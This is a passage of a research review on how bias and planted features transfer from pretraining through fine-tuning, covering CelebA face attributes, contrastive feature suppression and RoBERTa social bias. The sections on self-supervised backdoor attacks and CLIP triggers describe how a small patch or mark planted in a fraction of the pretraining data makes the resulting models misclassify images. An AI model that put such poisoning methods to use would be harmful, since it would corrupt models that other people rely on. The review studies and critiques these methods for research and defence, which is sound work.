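With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the gender-pretrained model had a larger gap than the most biased control on four attributes: earrings, blond hair, brown hair and eyebags. On the other seven it was no more biased than the controls. The table also includes the proportions that Ramaswamy and colleagues report for CelebA's training set.

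| Attribute | Larger group among people with it | More biased after gender pretraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 97% women | Yes |
| Blond hair | 94% women | Yes |
| Eyebags | 71% men | Yes |
| Brown hair | 69% women | Yes |
| Grey hair | 86% men | No |
| Glasses | 80% men | No |
| High cheekbones | 72% women | No |
| Smiling | 65% women | No |
| Mouth slightly open | 63% women | No |
| Narrow eyes | 56% women | No |
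| Black hair | 52% men | No |

The count of four is weak evidence by itself. If gender pretraining made no difference, the gender-pretrained model would have the largest gap of the four models on about one attribute in four. It would have the largest gap on at least four of the eleven attributes about 29% of the time, assuming the attributes are independent. The count is stronger evidence if the differences between models are large compared with the variation between the five runs of each model.

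Wang and Russakovsky next asked what distinguishes the affected attributes. One possible factor was the attribute's correlation level with gender in the fine-tuning data, which for eyebags is the share of people with eyebags who are women. They did not vary how strongly they planted gender in pretraining.

The other candidate was salience, or how easy the attribute is to learn compared with gender. To measure it for earrings, they would train a classifier on a set in which half the people are men with earrings and half are women without, so that gender and earrings predict the label equally well. They would then test it on equal numbers of all four combinations. If its scores track gender more closely than earrings, gender is more salient. They would repeat this with a second training set that reverses the pairing. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who devised the test, found that gender was easier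 to learn than every attribute they tried except hats and glasses. That may be why glasses were unaffected although 80% of the people wearing them are men.

Wang and Russakovsky put both factors into a regression with 22 observations, two for each attribute. One used the natural correlation, and the other used a subset of images chosen to make the correlation 80%.

| Factor | Coefficient | 95% interval |
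|---|---|---|
| Correlation level in the fine-tuning data | 2.19 | 0.53 to 3.85 |
| Salience of gender relative to the attribute | 1.30 | 0.27 to 2.34 |

Both coefficients are positive, meaning that gender pretraining made more difference when the fine-tuning data linked the attribute more closely to gender, and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute. The intervals are wide and the two factors have different scales, so the larger coefficient for correlation does not mean that it matters more. The evidence on salience is also limited because each attribute has only one salience value, so the 22 observations contain only eleven values. Salient attributes may also differ from the others in other ways.

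### From 16 photographs to 130,000

In the sample-size experiment, Wang and Russakovsky compared the gender-pretrained model with one of the controls and with a network trained from scratch. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen face with the attribute gets a higher score than a randomly chosen face without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

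On small samples, the gender-pretrained model typically had a larger gender gap than the control. The difference disappeared at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eyebags. The network trained from scratch was fairer than both on small samples, but much less accurate. With the full dataset, all three had the same accuracy and gender gap.

At that point, the source model no longer has an effect, but a gap between men and women may remain. Any such gap reflects the fine-tuning data and the difficulty of the task.

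The curves also make it doubtful that earrings shows transfer at 1,024 images. Earrings is one of the four attributes affected at that size, but its curves had already met near 512 images. Although the comparison that found four affected attributes uses the most biased control and the curves use the most accurate one, any remaining effect at 1,024 images must be small.

Wang and Russakovsky say eyebags took eight times as many images as earrings because earrings are more salient and have a lower correlation level. The first reason is plausible. An earring is a distinct object, whereas bags under the eyes shade gradually into ordinary skin, so a network may need many more examples before it stops relying on gender. The second reason does not fit CelebA's natural proportions, in which 97% of people with earrings are women and only 71% of people with eyebags are men.

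A strong correlation between gender and earrings could even make the curves meet sooner. If a sample of 512 images has the same mix as CelebA's training set, it contains about 96 people with earrings, of whom about three are men. Gender helps predict earrings in such a sample, so fine-tuning can teach every network to use it, including the control. The two source models can therefore end up alike because the control has become more biased, rather than because the gender-pretrained model has become less biased. The women without earrings limit this effect, since a classifier that used only gender would misclassify them.

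Theory gives a reason to expect convergence with enough data. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) prove for logistic regression that training to the minimum of the loss erases the effect of the starting weights in every direction that the fine-tuning data span. This extends the earlier result for squared loss to data that the classifier can't fit perfectly. Gender varies from face to face, so it is inside the span, unlike a trigger that never appears in clean data. However, the theorem assumes that training converges, and larger samples usually come with more training steps, so part of the benefit of 4,096 images may come from longer training.

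Wang and Russakovsky's experiments with COCO photographs of everyday scenes show that the two figures are not general thresholds. They pretrained one model to recognise gender in another collection, Open Images, and a control to recognise outdoor parks. They then split COCO into two halves according to how well the objects in a picture predicted the gender of the person in it. On the half where objects predicted gender better, the choice of pretrained model affected the final bias, and the effect was larger with 10,000 fine-tuning images than with 1,000. On the other half, the choice made no difference.

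Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the first half was so skewed that the network kept benefiting from using gender as the data grew. In a third version of COCO, they blurred all the objects to make the objects less salient than the people. The choice of source model also mattered in this version, but its effect shrank as the number of images grew. More data can therefore widen or narrow the difference between source models, depending on which cues help the network fit the data.

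Evidence from ordinary pretrained models is harder to interpret. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (Ranjit, Ray and colleagues, 2023) compared how closely six models associated objects with men and women before and after fine-tuning. In five of the six, fine-tuning on COCO changed the ranking of these associations less than fine-tuning on the much larger Open Images did. Ranjit and colleagues attribute this to dataset size, but they also measured the associations on different test pictures for each dataset, which could account for some of the difference.

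### Changing the mix of fine-tuning images

Collecting thousands more images may be impossible, so Wang and Russakovsky also tried keeping the number of fine-tuning images at 1,024 and changing the proportions. For eyebags, they built a test set in which 20% of the people with the attribute were women, then varied this share only in the fine-tuning data. In a second version, they had no new images to add, so they reweighted the existing ones. For example, counting each woman with eyebags about 1.7 times raises the share from 20% to 30%.

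These tests used ordinary source models instead of the gender-pretrained one. The table gives the results for MoCo, a publicly available model that was both the most accurate and the most biased of those tested on eyebags.

| Women among people with eyebags | AUC, new images | Gender gap, new images | AUC, reweighting | Gender gap, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
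| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Swapping ten men for ten women in every hundred people with eyebags cut the gap by about 40% without lowering performance. Swapping another ten nearly closed the gap but lowered AUC by 0.03. Reweighting helped less, perhaps because it gave more weight to the same few women and so taught the network little about what eyebags look like on other women. With only 128 fine-tuning images, the share of women had to change more to reduce the gap.

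Object recognition in COCO gave a similar but noisier result. A model pretrained on pictures of places recognised chairs with an AUC of 0.84 and a gap of −0.024. Raising the share of women among people pictured with chairs from 20% to 40% left the AUC the same and reduced the gap to −0.002.

These results are useful to a developer who wants a fairer classifier, but they are weaker evidence about bias transfer. MoCo has no matching model pretrained without the gender cue, so some or all of its initial gap of −0.46 may have come from the fine-tuning data, which linked eyebags to men. About nine-tenths of the gap disappeared before those data were balanced. If MoCo had learned a strong link between men and eyebags in pretraining, we would expect more of the gap to remain. To show that a new mix removes an inherited bias, the experiment would need to fine-tune the gender-pretrained model and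 its controls on that mix.

The makeup of the fine-tuning set can matter far more than its size. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model to classify hair colour on 64 carefully chosen examples in which hair colour did not have its usual link to gender. This model was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA. They also tinted ImageNet pictures so that the tint predicted the label in the fine-tuning data but not in the test data. Models pretrained on other data were hardly more robust to this change than models trained from scratch.

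Wang and Russakovsky found that a small change in the fine-tuning mix could also help when pretraining left out one kind of example. They pretrained two models on faces, each with a different variety of an attribute, such as blond or brown for light hair, then fine-tuned both models on both varieties. With 128 fine-tuning images, the model that had not seen a variety in pretraining scored 0.124 lower in AUC on it than the model that had. With 1,024 images, the gap was 0.036. When the missed variety made up only 10% of the positive fine-tuning examples, raising its share to 30% closed the gap for 6 of 12 pairs with 128 images and for 8 of 12 with 1,024.

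### Does freezing explain the disagreement?

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues were more pessimistic about correcting bias through fine-tuning probably because Salman's team froze layers. That explanation fits the yellow-square result, where the effect disappeared on balanced data once every layer could change, but not the face result, where a gender bias survived fine-tuning of the whole network on 10,000 balanced photographs. The curves for eyebags met at less than half that number.

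Freezing a pretrained model doesn't guarantee that its bias carries over, either. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) built ten systems that answer questions about pictures and write captions. Each used a different version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with their captions. They froze both CLIP and the language model and trained only a small network to connect them. Across 28 comparisons, they found no statistically significant correlation between the bias of the CLIP model and that of the finished system. The connecting networks' outputs were also much more alike across systems than the original CLIP models' outputs were. With only ten systems, however, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, because a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. The strongest they found was 0.61.

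The two face experiments differ in much more than freezing:

| | Salman and colleagues | Wang and Russakovsky |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| Pretraining task | Age, with gender as a clue | Gender |
| Fine-tuning task | Age | Eleven other attributes |
| Link between gender and label in fine-tuning | None | Natural, or set at 80% |
| Comparison | Same task, without the clue | Hats, fringes or chubby faces |
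| Measure | Difference in accuracy | Difference in false positive rate |
| Fine-tuning settings | One listed setting | Best of 20 by validation loss |

The difference in measures probably doesn't explain the disagreement. A model's tendency to call men old may not show up in overall accuracy, but its false positive rate for "old" would still be higher for men than for women. Wang and Russakovsky's measure should therefore detect this kind of bias at least as well as overall accuracy does, yet they found less of it.

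The search for good settings might matter more. Wang and Russakovsky tried five learning rates and four levels of weight decay and kept the combination with the lowest loss on validation images. On balanced faces, relying on gender causes errors, so this search would tend to favour settings that remove the reliance. The box experiments showed how much the learning rate alone can change the outcome. Salman and colleagues list only one learning rate for faces, 0.05, and a different one might have removed more of the bias. Using ResNet-18 may also have helped the bias persist, since it seemed the least robust architecture in their yellow-square tests.

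A larger difference is what the source models had learned. Salman and colleagues' model had learned to predict age partly from gender, and was then fine-tuned to predict age again. Its age features may have mixed the two, but they were already useful for the new task, so fine-tuning was less likely to replace them. Wang and Russakovsky's model had learned to detect gender but had never used it to predict eyebags or earrings, so it could learn that link only from the fine-tuning data. Black hair and narrow eyes, the attributes closest to balance in CelebA, were both unaffected with just 1,024 fine-tuning images, which fits this account.

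Age is also difficult. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' tests, only four other attributes were harder to learn than "young." Wang and Russakovsky's results suggest that gender should be especially hard to remove from such a difficult task, and 10,000 images may not be enough.

The age labels could also make gender useful for predicting the label, even when the numbers of young and old men and women are equal. If men labelled young look older than women labelled young, then of two people who look the same age, the man is more likely to be labelled young. But a network that learned this would associate men with youth, which works against the planted link between men and old age. The clean twin was also fine-tuned on the same labels, so the labels alone can't explain why the planted model stayed more biased than its twin.

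No experiment has isolated any of these differences, so the transfer that Salman and colleagues saw on balanced faces remains unexplained. A direct test would pretrain two networks to recognise eyebags, one on faces where gender helps predict the label and one on faces where it doesn't. It would then fine-tune every layer of both networks on balanced samples of increasing size, starting at 16 images, with several learning rates. If the networks still differed at 10,000 images, the inherited link between gender and the label would be a better explanation than frozen layers or something peculiar to age.

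## Planted features when pretraining uses no labels

The experiments on squares, boxes and gender all used labelled images for pretraining. Many source models instead learn from unlabelled images or from images with captions. MoCo, which Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned to detect eyebags, learns from unlabelled images. A final model can also inherit a reliance on a planted feature from this kind of pretraining, but the planted feature can also stop the source model from learning useful features.

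### Contrastive pretraining

Contrastive pretraining replaces labels with a matching task. Experimenters make two altered copies, called views, of each image in a batch, usually by cropping at random and changing the colours. A network called the encoder turns each view into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the encoder so that two views of the same image get similar lists and views of different images get dissimilar ones.

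In SimCLR, a standard version of the method, the loss for a view i with partner j is

−log [ exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ exp(s_ik / τ) ],

where s is the similarity of two lists, from −1 to 1, and the sum runs over every other view k in the batch. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose a batch has four images, so each view has one partner and six other views to tell it from. If the partner's similarity is 0.8, the others' is 0.2 and τ is 0.2, the fraction is 0.77 and the loss is 0.26. If all seven were equally similar, the loss would be 1.95.

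The encoder can lower this loss by using anything that the two views share and other images lack, such as the shape of a dog or an unusual tint. The choice of alterations therefore matters a lot. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* that encoders trained without random colour changes learn significantly worse features, because they can match the views largely by colour alone.

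Prevalence means the same here as with labelled data, but predictiveness needs a new definition because there is no label to predict. It can mean how reliably the feature indicates other content in the image. For example, *CleanCLIP* (2023) describes adding a mark to 1,500 of about three million captioned images, choosing only images whose captions already mentioned a banana. The mark is rare but always occurs with "banana". Predictiveness can also mean how much the feature helps to match views of the same image by identifying that image. A different serial number on each image would be enough by itself to match the views, while a mark that looks the same on every image would not help.

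### Random bits and large digits

Chen and colleagues planted features that identify individual images. In one experiment they gave each picture a random number, written in binary as extra channels alongside red, green and blue. Cropping and colour changes did not affect these channels, so both views of a picture carried the same number. After pretraining, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its output to recognise what the picture showed. This is fixed-feature transfer used as a measuring tool.

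On handwritten digits, the probe's accuracy dropped quickly once the number had a few bits. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder completely ignore the colour picture, although each one contains 24,576 bits of raw data. The same happened on ImageNet, and changing the batch size or the type of contrastive loss did not prevent it.

So few bits are enough because they can nearly identify an image within its batch. In a batch of 1,024 images, about 32 other images share a 5-bit number, but on average only one other image shares a 10-bit number. An encoder that reads the 10-bit number can almost solve the matching task, so it gains little by learning about the picture. Larger batches make the task harder again, but offsetting each extra bit requires doubling the batch size. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would require more than a billion images per batch.

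Real images don't have spare channels that escape every alteration, so this is close to a worst case. Another of their experiments used a more ordinary feature. They placed two handwritten digits on a canvas, keeping one at 20 by 20 pixels and making the other larger. The table gives a linear probe's accuracy on the small digit, in per cent.

| Width of the other digit (pixels) | Supervised | Contrastive, τ = 0.05 | Contrastive, τ = 0.2 | Untrained network |
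|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 16.5 |
| 40 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.3 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 16.6 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 | 16.6 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 | 16.5 |

The large digit could be read with at least 97% accuracy throughout. At the higher temperature, the encoder learned almost nothing about the small digit once the large one was three times as wide. The lower temperature delayed this but didn't prevent it.

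### Crowding out and reliance

Researchers call this effect feature suppression. The encoder learns the planted feature at the expense of useful ones, which is different from a downstream model relying on the planted feature. Chen and colleagues' random numbers were unrelated to what the pictures showed, so they gave a classifier trained on the encoder's output no basis for linking a particular number with "dog". The classifier did badly because the encoder's output contained little information about dogs.

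The two problems also show up in different tests. Unlike reliance, crowding out lowers accuracy on clean images, so a developer can see that the model performs poorly but can't tell why from that result.

*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a feature as suppressed if no weighted sum of the encoder's outputs reproduces it exactly. The encoder may still carry information about such a feature in a form that a more complex classifier could use, so a failed linear probe does not prove that the information is gone.

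Crowding out also happens with labelled data. When Lubana and colleagues put a box on every labelled picture, their networks became insensitive to the rest of the image. But labels can also protect a feature. Chen and colleagues pasted handwritten digits over ImageNet photographs and found that using more distinct digits sharply reduced what a contrastive encoder learned about the photographs. The extra digits made little difference to a network trained with ImageNet labels, which the digits did not help to predict. A generative model trained to reconstruct its input was also much less affected by the random bits, presumably because it could not reconstruct the picture from the bits alone.

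### A mark on one class of unlabelled images

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, tested whether models came to rely on a planted feature. They used 100 ImageNet classes and added a small coloured patch to half of the images in one class, such as Rottweilers (about 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset). They pretrained encoders on the resulting dataset without labels, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on either 1% of the clean labelled images, about 13 per class, or 10%.

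The table shows how many test images from other classes the classifier assigned to the marked class. Each figure is an average over ten class-patch pairs, and there appear to have been 5,000 test images.

| Pretraining method | Clean twin, patch added (1% labels) | Planted, no patch (1% labels) | Planted, patch added (1% labels) | Planted, patch added (10% labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 28 | 461 | 606 |
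| BYOL | 15 | 33 | 1,442 | 1,872 |
| MSF | 13 | 23 | 830 | 1,491 |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 54 | 58 | 46 |
| RotNet | 49 | 49 | 63 | 32 |

MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF all pull together views of one image, but only MoCo v2, which is contrastive, explicitly pushes other images away. In all three, the patch caused many false positives that the clean twin did not make, and using ten times as many clean labels increased the number of false positives. This fits the linear example, in which clean data never contradict the planted feature. A better-trained classifier may also be better at finding the direction in the encoder's output that represents Rottweilers, and the patch shifts the output in that direction too.

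The patch had little effect on Jigsaw, which learns by putting pieces of an image in order, or on RotNet, which learns by detecting how far an image has been rotated. But with 1% of the labels, their classifiers got only about 20% of clean images right, compared with 50% to 60% for the other three methods, so they may have learned the Rottweiler class too poorly for the patch to trigger it.

Counting false positives only for the target class can understate the damage. In the Rottweiler experiment with MSF, the patch produced only 14 false positives, but accuracy on patched images was 38.8%, compared with 53.9% for the matching clean model, so many errors must have gone to other classes. When Saha and colleagues used all 1,000 ImageNet classes and put the patch on Rottweiler images, the five most common wrong answers were all dog breeds, which shows that the frozen features still linked the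 patch with dogs.

With MoCo v2, the number of false positives depended on how many images were marked. Marking every image in the class, or 1% of the dataset, produced 1,683 false positives, while marking 0.05% produced barely more than a matching model trained on clean data did. Salman and colleagues saw no clear trend with prevalence after fine-tuning, possibly because fine-tuning replaced the last layer. A contrastive encoder has no layer of class labels to replace, so the link between mark and class has to form in the encoder, which developers keep.

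Saha and colleagues also came close to varying how well the patch predicted the class. They marked 5% of all images at random, so the patch indicated no particular class. Accuracy on patched images was 41.7%, about 5 points below that of a matching model pretrained without patches. They describe this as much less damage than marking a single class does, but their averages for MoCo v2 show a similar gap of 4.5 points for single-class marking. The clearer difference is that random marking took ten times as many marked images to produce a similar drop.

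In another control, only one of the two views contained the patch. False positives fell from 461 to 52, so the patch had its full effect only when it could help match the views.

There is little evidence on full-network fine-tuning. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and found 82 false positives, compared with 13 for an equivalent model pretrained without the planted feature. They note that the small effect could be due to either the pretraining method or the fine-tuning.

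Distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate the first one's outputs on clean images, worked better. Distilling with a quarter of the clean dataset cut false positives from 1,683 to 38 but lowered accuracy on clean images from 50.1% to 44.6%. The second network never sees the patch, so it has no chance to copy the first network's response to it.

### Matching numbers in images and captions

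CLIP applies contrastive training to images and text, pulling each image towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch. Its developers used about 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Anything that appears in both an image and its caption can help to match them, whether or not it describes the scene.

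Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, planted a feature by writing a number across the top of each image and adding the same number to the end of its captions. They trained a small model, VSE++, from scratch on these pairs and fine-tuned an existing CLIP model on them. When every image had its own number, both models matched test images and captions perfectly when the numbers were present. The table gives the percentage of test images for which a correct caption ranked first without the numbers.

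| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with unique numbers |
|---|---|---|
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 52.6 | 0.1 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 86.9 | 57.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 63.8 | 13.6 |

Before the planting, VSE++ had learned essentially nothing about how pictures relate to words, while CLIP had learned a great deal. CLIP still performed worse after Bleeker and colleagues fine-tuned it than it had before. Crowding out can therefore affect features a model has already learned, although the experiment does not show whether training erased them or only made them harder to use.

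The controls make it fairly clear that the numbers did harm by identifying which image and caption belonged together. Numbers on the images alone, or in the captions alone, did no harm to CLIP and little to VSE++, so the digits were not simply covering up useful content. Giving every pair the same number did not hurt CLIP. When every pair carried a number, the damage grew as the numbers became more varied and so more predictive of the pairing.

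Bleeker and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to also train the model to reconstruct the caption's meaning. This raised VSE++'s total retrieval score on Flickr30k from 3 to 275, compared with 409 when it was trained without the planted numbers. The second was to disturb whichever features the model was using to match images with captions, which helped CLIP but not VSE++.

They did not follow the planted training with clean fine-tuning, so their results do not show how quickly a model could recover. They also did not give an image and a caption describing it different numbers, which would have shown directly how much the models rely on the number relative to the scene.

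### Newer experiments

Crowding out also occurs in newer systems. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) added noise to videos of a moving dot and a swinging pendulum. When the noise pattern stayed fixed within each video but differed between videos, encoders learned to recognise the pattern, and probes could no longer find the dot or the pendulum's angle. More and longer videos did not help. Noise that changed in every frame did far less damage. The problem also largely disappeared when training compared each frame only with others from the same video, because a fixed pattern is the same in all of those frames and can't be used to tell them apart.

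Natural data can offer similar shortcuts. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, studied chest X-rays paired with reports. Many reports fit many X-rays equally well. If eight reports in a batch fit an image, an encoder that uses only the medical findings can give the one actually paired with it a probability of at most 1/8, so it can't get its loss below about 2.1 without using details that identify the individual pair. In their experiments, the loss kept falling while disease recognition peaked and then declined. The model's accuracy at locating an enlarged heart fell from 39.4% at its peak to 21.3% at the end, and its attention drifted to markers and medical devices. Counting every report that fits as a match largely removed the decline.

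Methods that do not push images apart can have the same problem. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the encoder's output for upcoming frames of a simple Pong game. One standard model encoded the scoreboard almost perfectly but lost the ball, even though a probe could read the ball fairly well from an untrained network. Karmann and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation rather than a matter of settings, although tuning the settings recovered most of the information about the ball in Pong. In their other two games, even the tuned versions lost some features.

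A developer may not notice during training that an encoder is losing what it learned. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained encoders on synthetic images. In nine of ten runs, the encoders learned the properties that generated the images and then partly lost them, while the training loss kept falling. Crowding out is only one possible explanation. A masked autoencoder trained on the same images showed no decline, which fits the earlier finding that models trained to reconstruct their input are less vulnerable.

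These newer experiments support the older results on crowding out, but they test encoders that are frozen or used as they are, so they provide little evidence about recovery through fine-tuning on clean data. The closest evidence is about whether fine-tuning reduces reliance on a planted feature. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) planted a trigger in CLIP models by training them further on marked pairs, then removed it effectively with 250,000 clean pairs, even when a few marked pairs were mixed in. But it used a fine-tuning method designed to remove triggers, and ordinary fine-tuning may be less effective.

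To measure how well a model recovers after a planted feature crowds out useful ones, experimenters could take the VSE++ model that Bleeker and colleagues trained with planted features and fine-tune it on increasing numbers of clean pairs. They could compare it with a VSE++ pretrained without the planted features and fine-tuned on the same pairs, and with a model trained from scratch on those pairs. If the first model did no better than the one trained from scratch, its pretraining would have been worthless for the new task. If it caught up with the cleanly pretrained model after a few hundred pairs, the useful features were probably still there in some form.

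## Changing the social bias of a language model before training a classifier on it

Most language models also learn without labels, by predicting missing or upcoming words. If their training text usually refers to nurses as "she" and surgeons as "he", they can learn this association. According to the bias transfer hypothesis, such stereotypes survive fine-tuning and lead to discriminatory decisions, for example by a program that sorts job applicants.

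Intrinsic bias is bias in the pretrained model, such as a tendency to expect "she" before "is a nurse". Extrinsic bias is bias in the finished classifier's decisions, such as recognising female surgeons less often than male ones. A correlation between the two does not show that intrinsic bias causes extrinsic bias, because the fine-tuning data may contain the same stereotypes as the pretraining data. To test for causation, researchers have to change the intrinsic bias and see whether the extrinsic bias changes with it.

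### Two classifiers built on RoBERTa

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) changed the social bias of RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model from 2019 that learns by filling in masked words. They then fine-tuned it for two tasks.

The first was to guess which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography. The dataset has over 400,000 biographies, and the researchers used a version without pronouns. For each occupation, they divided the share of she/her biographies that the classifier got right by the share of he/him biographies that it got right. To measure intrinsic bias, they put pronouns and occupations into sentences such as "she is a nurse" and computed

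log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he),

where p is the probability with the occupation in the sentence and π the probability with the occupation masked. Dividing by π corrects for a model that simply finds "he" more likely everywhere. If "nurse" raises the probability for "she" from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers it for "he" from 0.4 to 0.2, the score is log 3 + log 2, or about 1.8.

The second task was to detect toxic comments among just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Here the intrinsic measure was how negative RoBERTa's suggestions were for the blank in sentences like "my gay friend is ___". The extrinsic measure was how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, relative to its overall rate. (The formula printed in the paper counts toxic comments that the classifier missed, but the text describes false alarms, so this is probably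 a slip.)

Steed and colleagues changed the model before fine-tuning in three ways. They replaced all its weights with random ones, which amounts to no pretraining. They added random noise to its word vectors. And they applied SentDebias, a method that finds the directions v_j in which word vectors differ by gender and replaces each vector h with

h − γ Σ ⟨h, v_j⟩ v_j.

Setting γ = 1 removes the gender component. The researchers tried values up to 50. At 50, this formula would reverse the component and make it 49 times as large.

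The table shows how closely the finished classifier's biases, across occupations or identity terms, correlated with those of a classifier built on unaltered RoBERTa.

| Change before fine-tuning | Occupations | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.96 | not reported |

A correlation would stay at 1 even if every bias halved, so these figures show only that the pattern of biases persisted. On the occupation task, the sizes of the biases also changed little. After SentDebias, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a he/him biography as from a she/her one. On the toxicity task, noise or the lack of pretraining moved the typical bias slightly towards zero, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink.

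The hypothesis may have been hard to confirm with the occupation test, because the intrinsic measure concerns pronouns and the classifier's inputs contained none. A link between "she" and "nurse" could affect the classifier's decisions only through other words, such as "mother". The toxicity classifier's inputs, by contrast, contained the same identity terms as the intrinsic test.

### What the regression attributes to each stage

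In the unaltered model, intrinsic and extrinsic bias were correlated, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. To find out why, Steed and colleagues predicted extrinsic bias from intrinsic bias and a property of the fine-tuning data. For occupations, this property was the share of biographies with she/her pronouns, and for identity terms, the share of mentions in toxic comments.

| Task and models | Coefficient on intrinsic bias | Coefficient on fine-tuning data |
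|---|---|---|
| Occupations, unaltered RoBERTa | −0.068 | 0.485 |
| Occupations, all pretrained versions | −0.018 | 0.633 |
| Toxicity, unaltered RoBERTa | 0.591 | 0.650 |
| Toxicity, all pretrained versions | 0.376 | 0.626 |

For occupations, the fine-tuning data explain nearly all of the classifier's bias. The coefficient on intrinsic bias is 0.043 when it is the only predictor, but turns slightly negative once the regression includes the share of she/her biographies. RoBERTa tends to predict "she" for occupations where most of the biographies are women's, so intrinsic bias had been acting as a proxy for that share.

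Steed and colleagues draw the same conclusion for toxicity, but the evidence there is weaker. In the unaltered model the two coefficients are almost equal, and adding the fine-tuning data to the regression barely changes the one on intrinsic bias, from 0.57 to 0.59. With a different intrinsic measure, it falls from 0.40 to 0.29 and is no longer statistically significant. The regressions also treat several test sentences about the same occupation or term as separate observations. The 140 observations for occupations in unaltered RoBERTa come from 28 occupations, so the estimates are less certain than they look.

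The regression also doesn't show what would happen if a developer changed the fine-tuning data. Steed and colleagues tested this by removing biographies until each occupation had equal numbers with each set of pronouns. The classifier's biases hardly changed (the correlation with the original was 0.94). They suggest that the share of she/her biographies is only a rough indicator of bias in the data, since balancing the numbers does not change how the biographies describe men and women.

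### Removing every mention of a group

Another test on the toxicity task comes closest to fine-tuning on clean data. Steed and colleagues deleted comments that mentioned the identity terms, then fine-tuned RoBERTa and a randomly initialised copy. The table again shows the correlation with the ordinary classifier's biases.

| Starting weights | All comments kept | Toxic mentions removed | All mentions removed |
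|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Random | 0.64 | −0.11 | 0.09 |

The pretrained model kept almost the same pattern of bias even though the fine-tuning data never mentioned these groups. It labelled the word "gay" toxic even on its own. The randomly initialised model lost the pattern, as we would expect if it had nowhere else to learn it. As in the linear example, bias transferred from pretraining even though the fine-tuning data was clean.

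The first column shows why the headline result looks so different. When the mentions stay in, the fine-tuning data can teach much of the same bias to a model with no pretraining. Because either source is enough to produce the bias, removing one changes little. The paper's advice to concentrate on the fine-tuning data is sensible when that data is full of stereotypes, but it would be a mistake to infer that pretraining has no lasting effect.

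### A bias reduction that partly carried over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had reported a more hopeful result for intervening early. Between pretraining and the final fine-tuning, they trained RoBERTa on a labelled task while penalising bias. They then replaced the last layer and fine-tuned the whole network on the final task with no penalty.

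For hate speech, the penalty targeted words that name groups, such as "Muslim". The loss included a term proportional to the square of the change in the prediction when the word was left out. If deleting "Muslim" lowers the hate score from 0.7 to 0.2, the squared change is 0.25. The gender method instead trained the network so that a second classifier could not recover gender from its internal features.

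The table gives a bias score on 77,000 sentences made from templates. The score adds up how far each group's false positive rate is from the overall rate, so lower is better. Gab and Stormfront are the websites the hate-speech datasets come from.

| Intermediate data → final data | No intermediate stage | Ordinary intermediate stage | Intermediate stage with penalty | Penalty in final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
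| Gab, one half → other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The control is a model given the same intermediate training without the penalty. When the data for both training stages came from Gab, the penalty clearly made a difference. When the stages used different datasets, most of the improvement came from the extra training, and the penalty's additional effect was smaller than the variation between runs.

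Results on two other tasks were mixed. An upstream penalty raised accuracy on harmless tweets in African American English from 79.0% to 81.2%, but ordinary intermediate training on two datasets reached 81.1% without a penalty. For coreference (working out whom a pronoun refers to), the intermediate task was predicting occupations. Training on that task widened the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 8.0 to 10.5 points, and adding the penalty reduced it only to 9.3.

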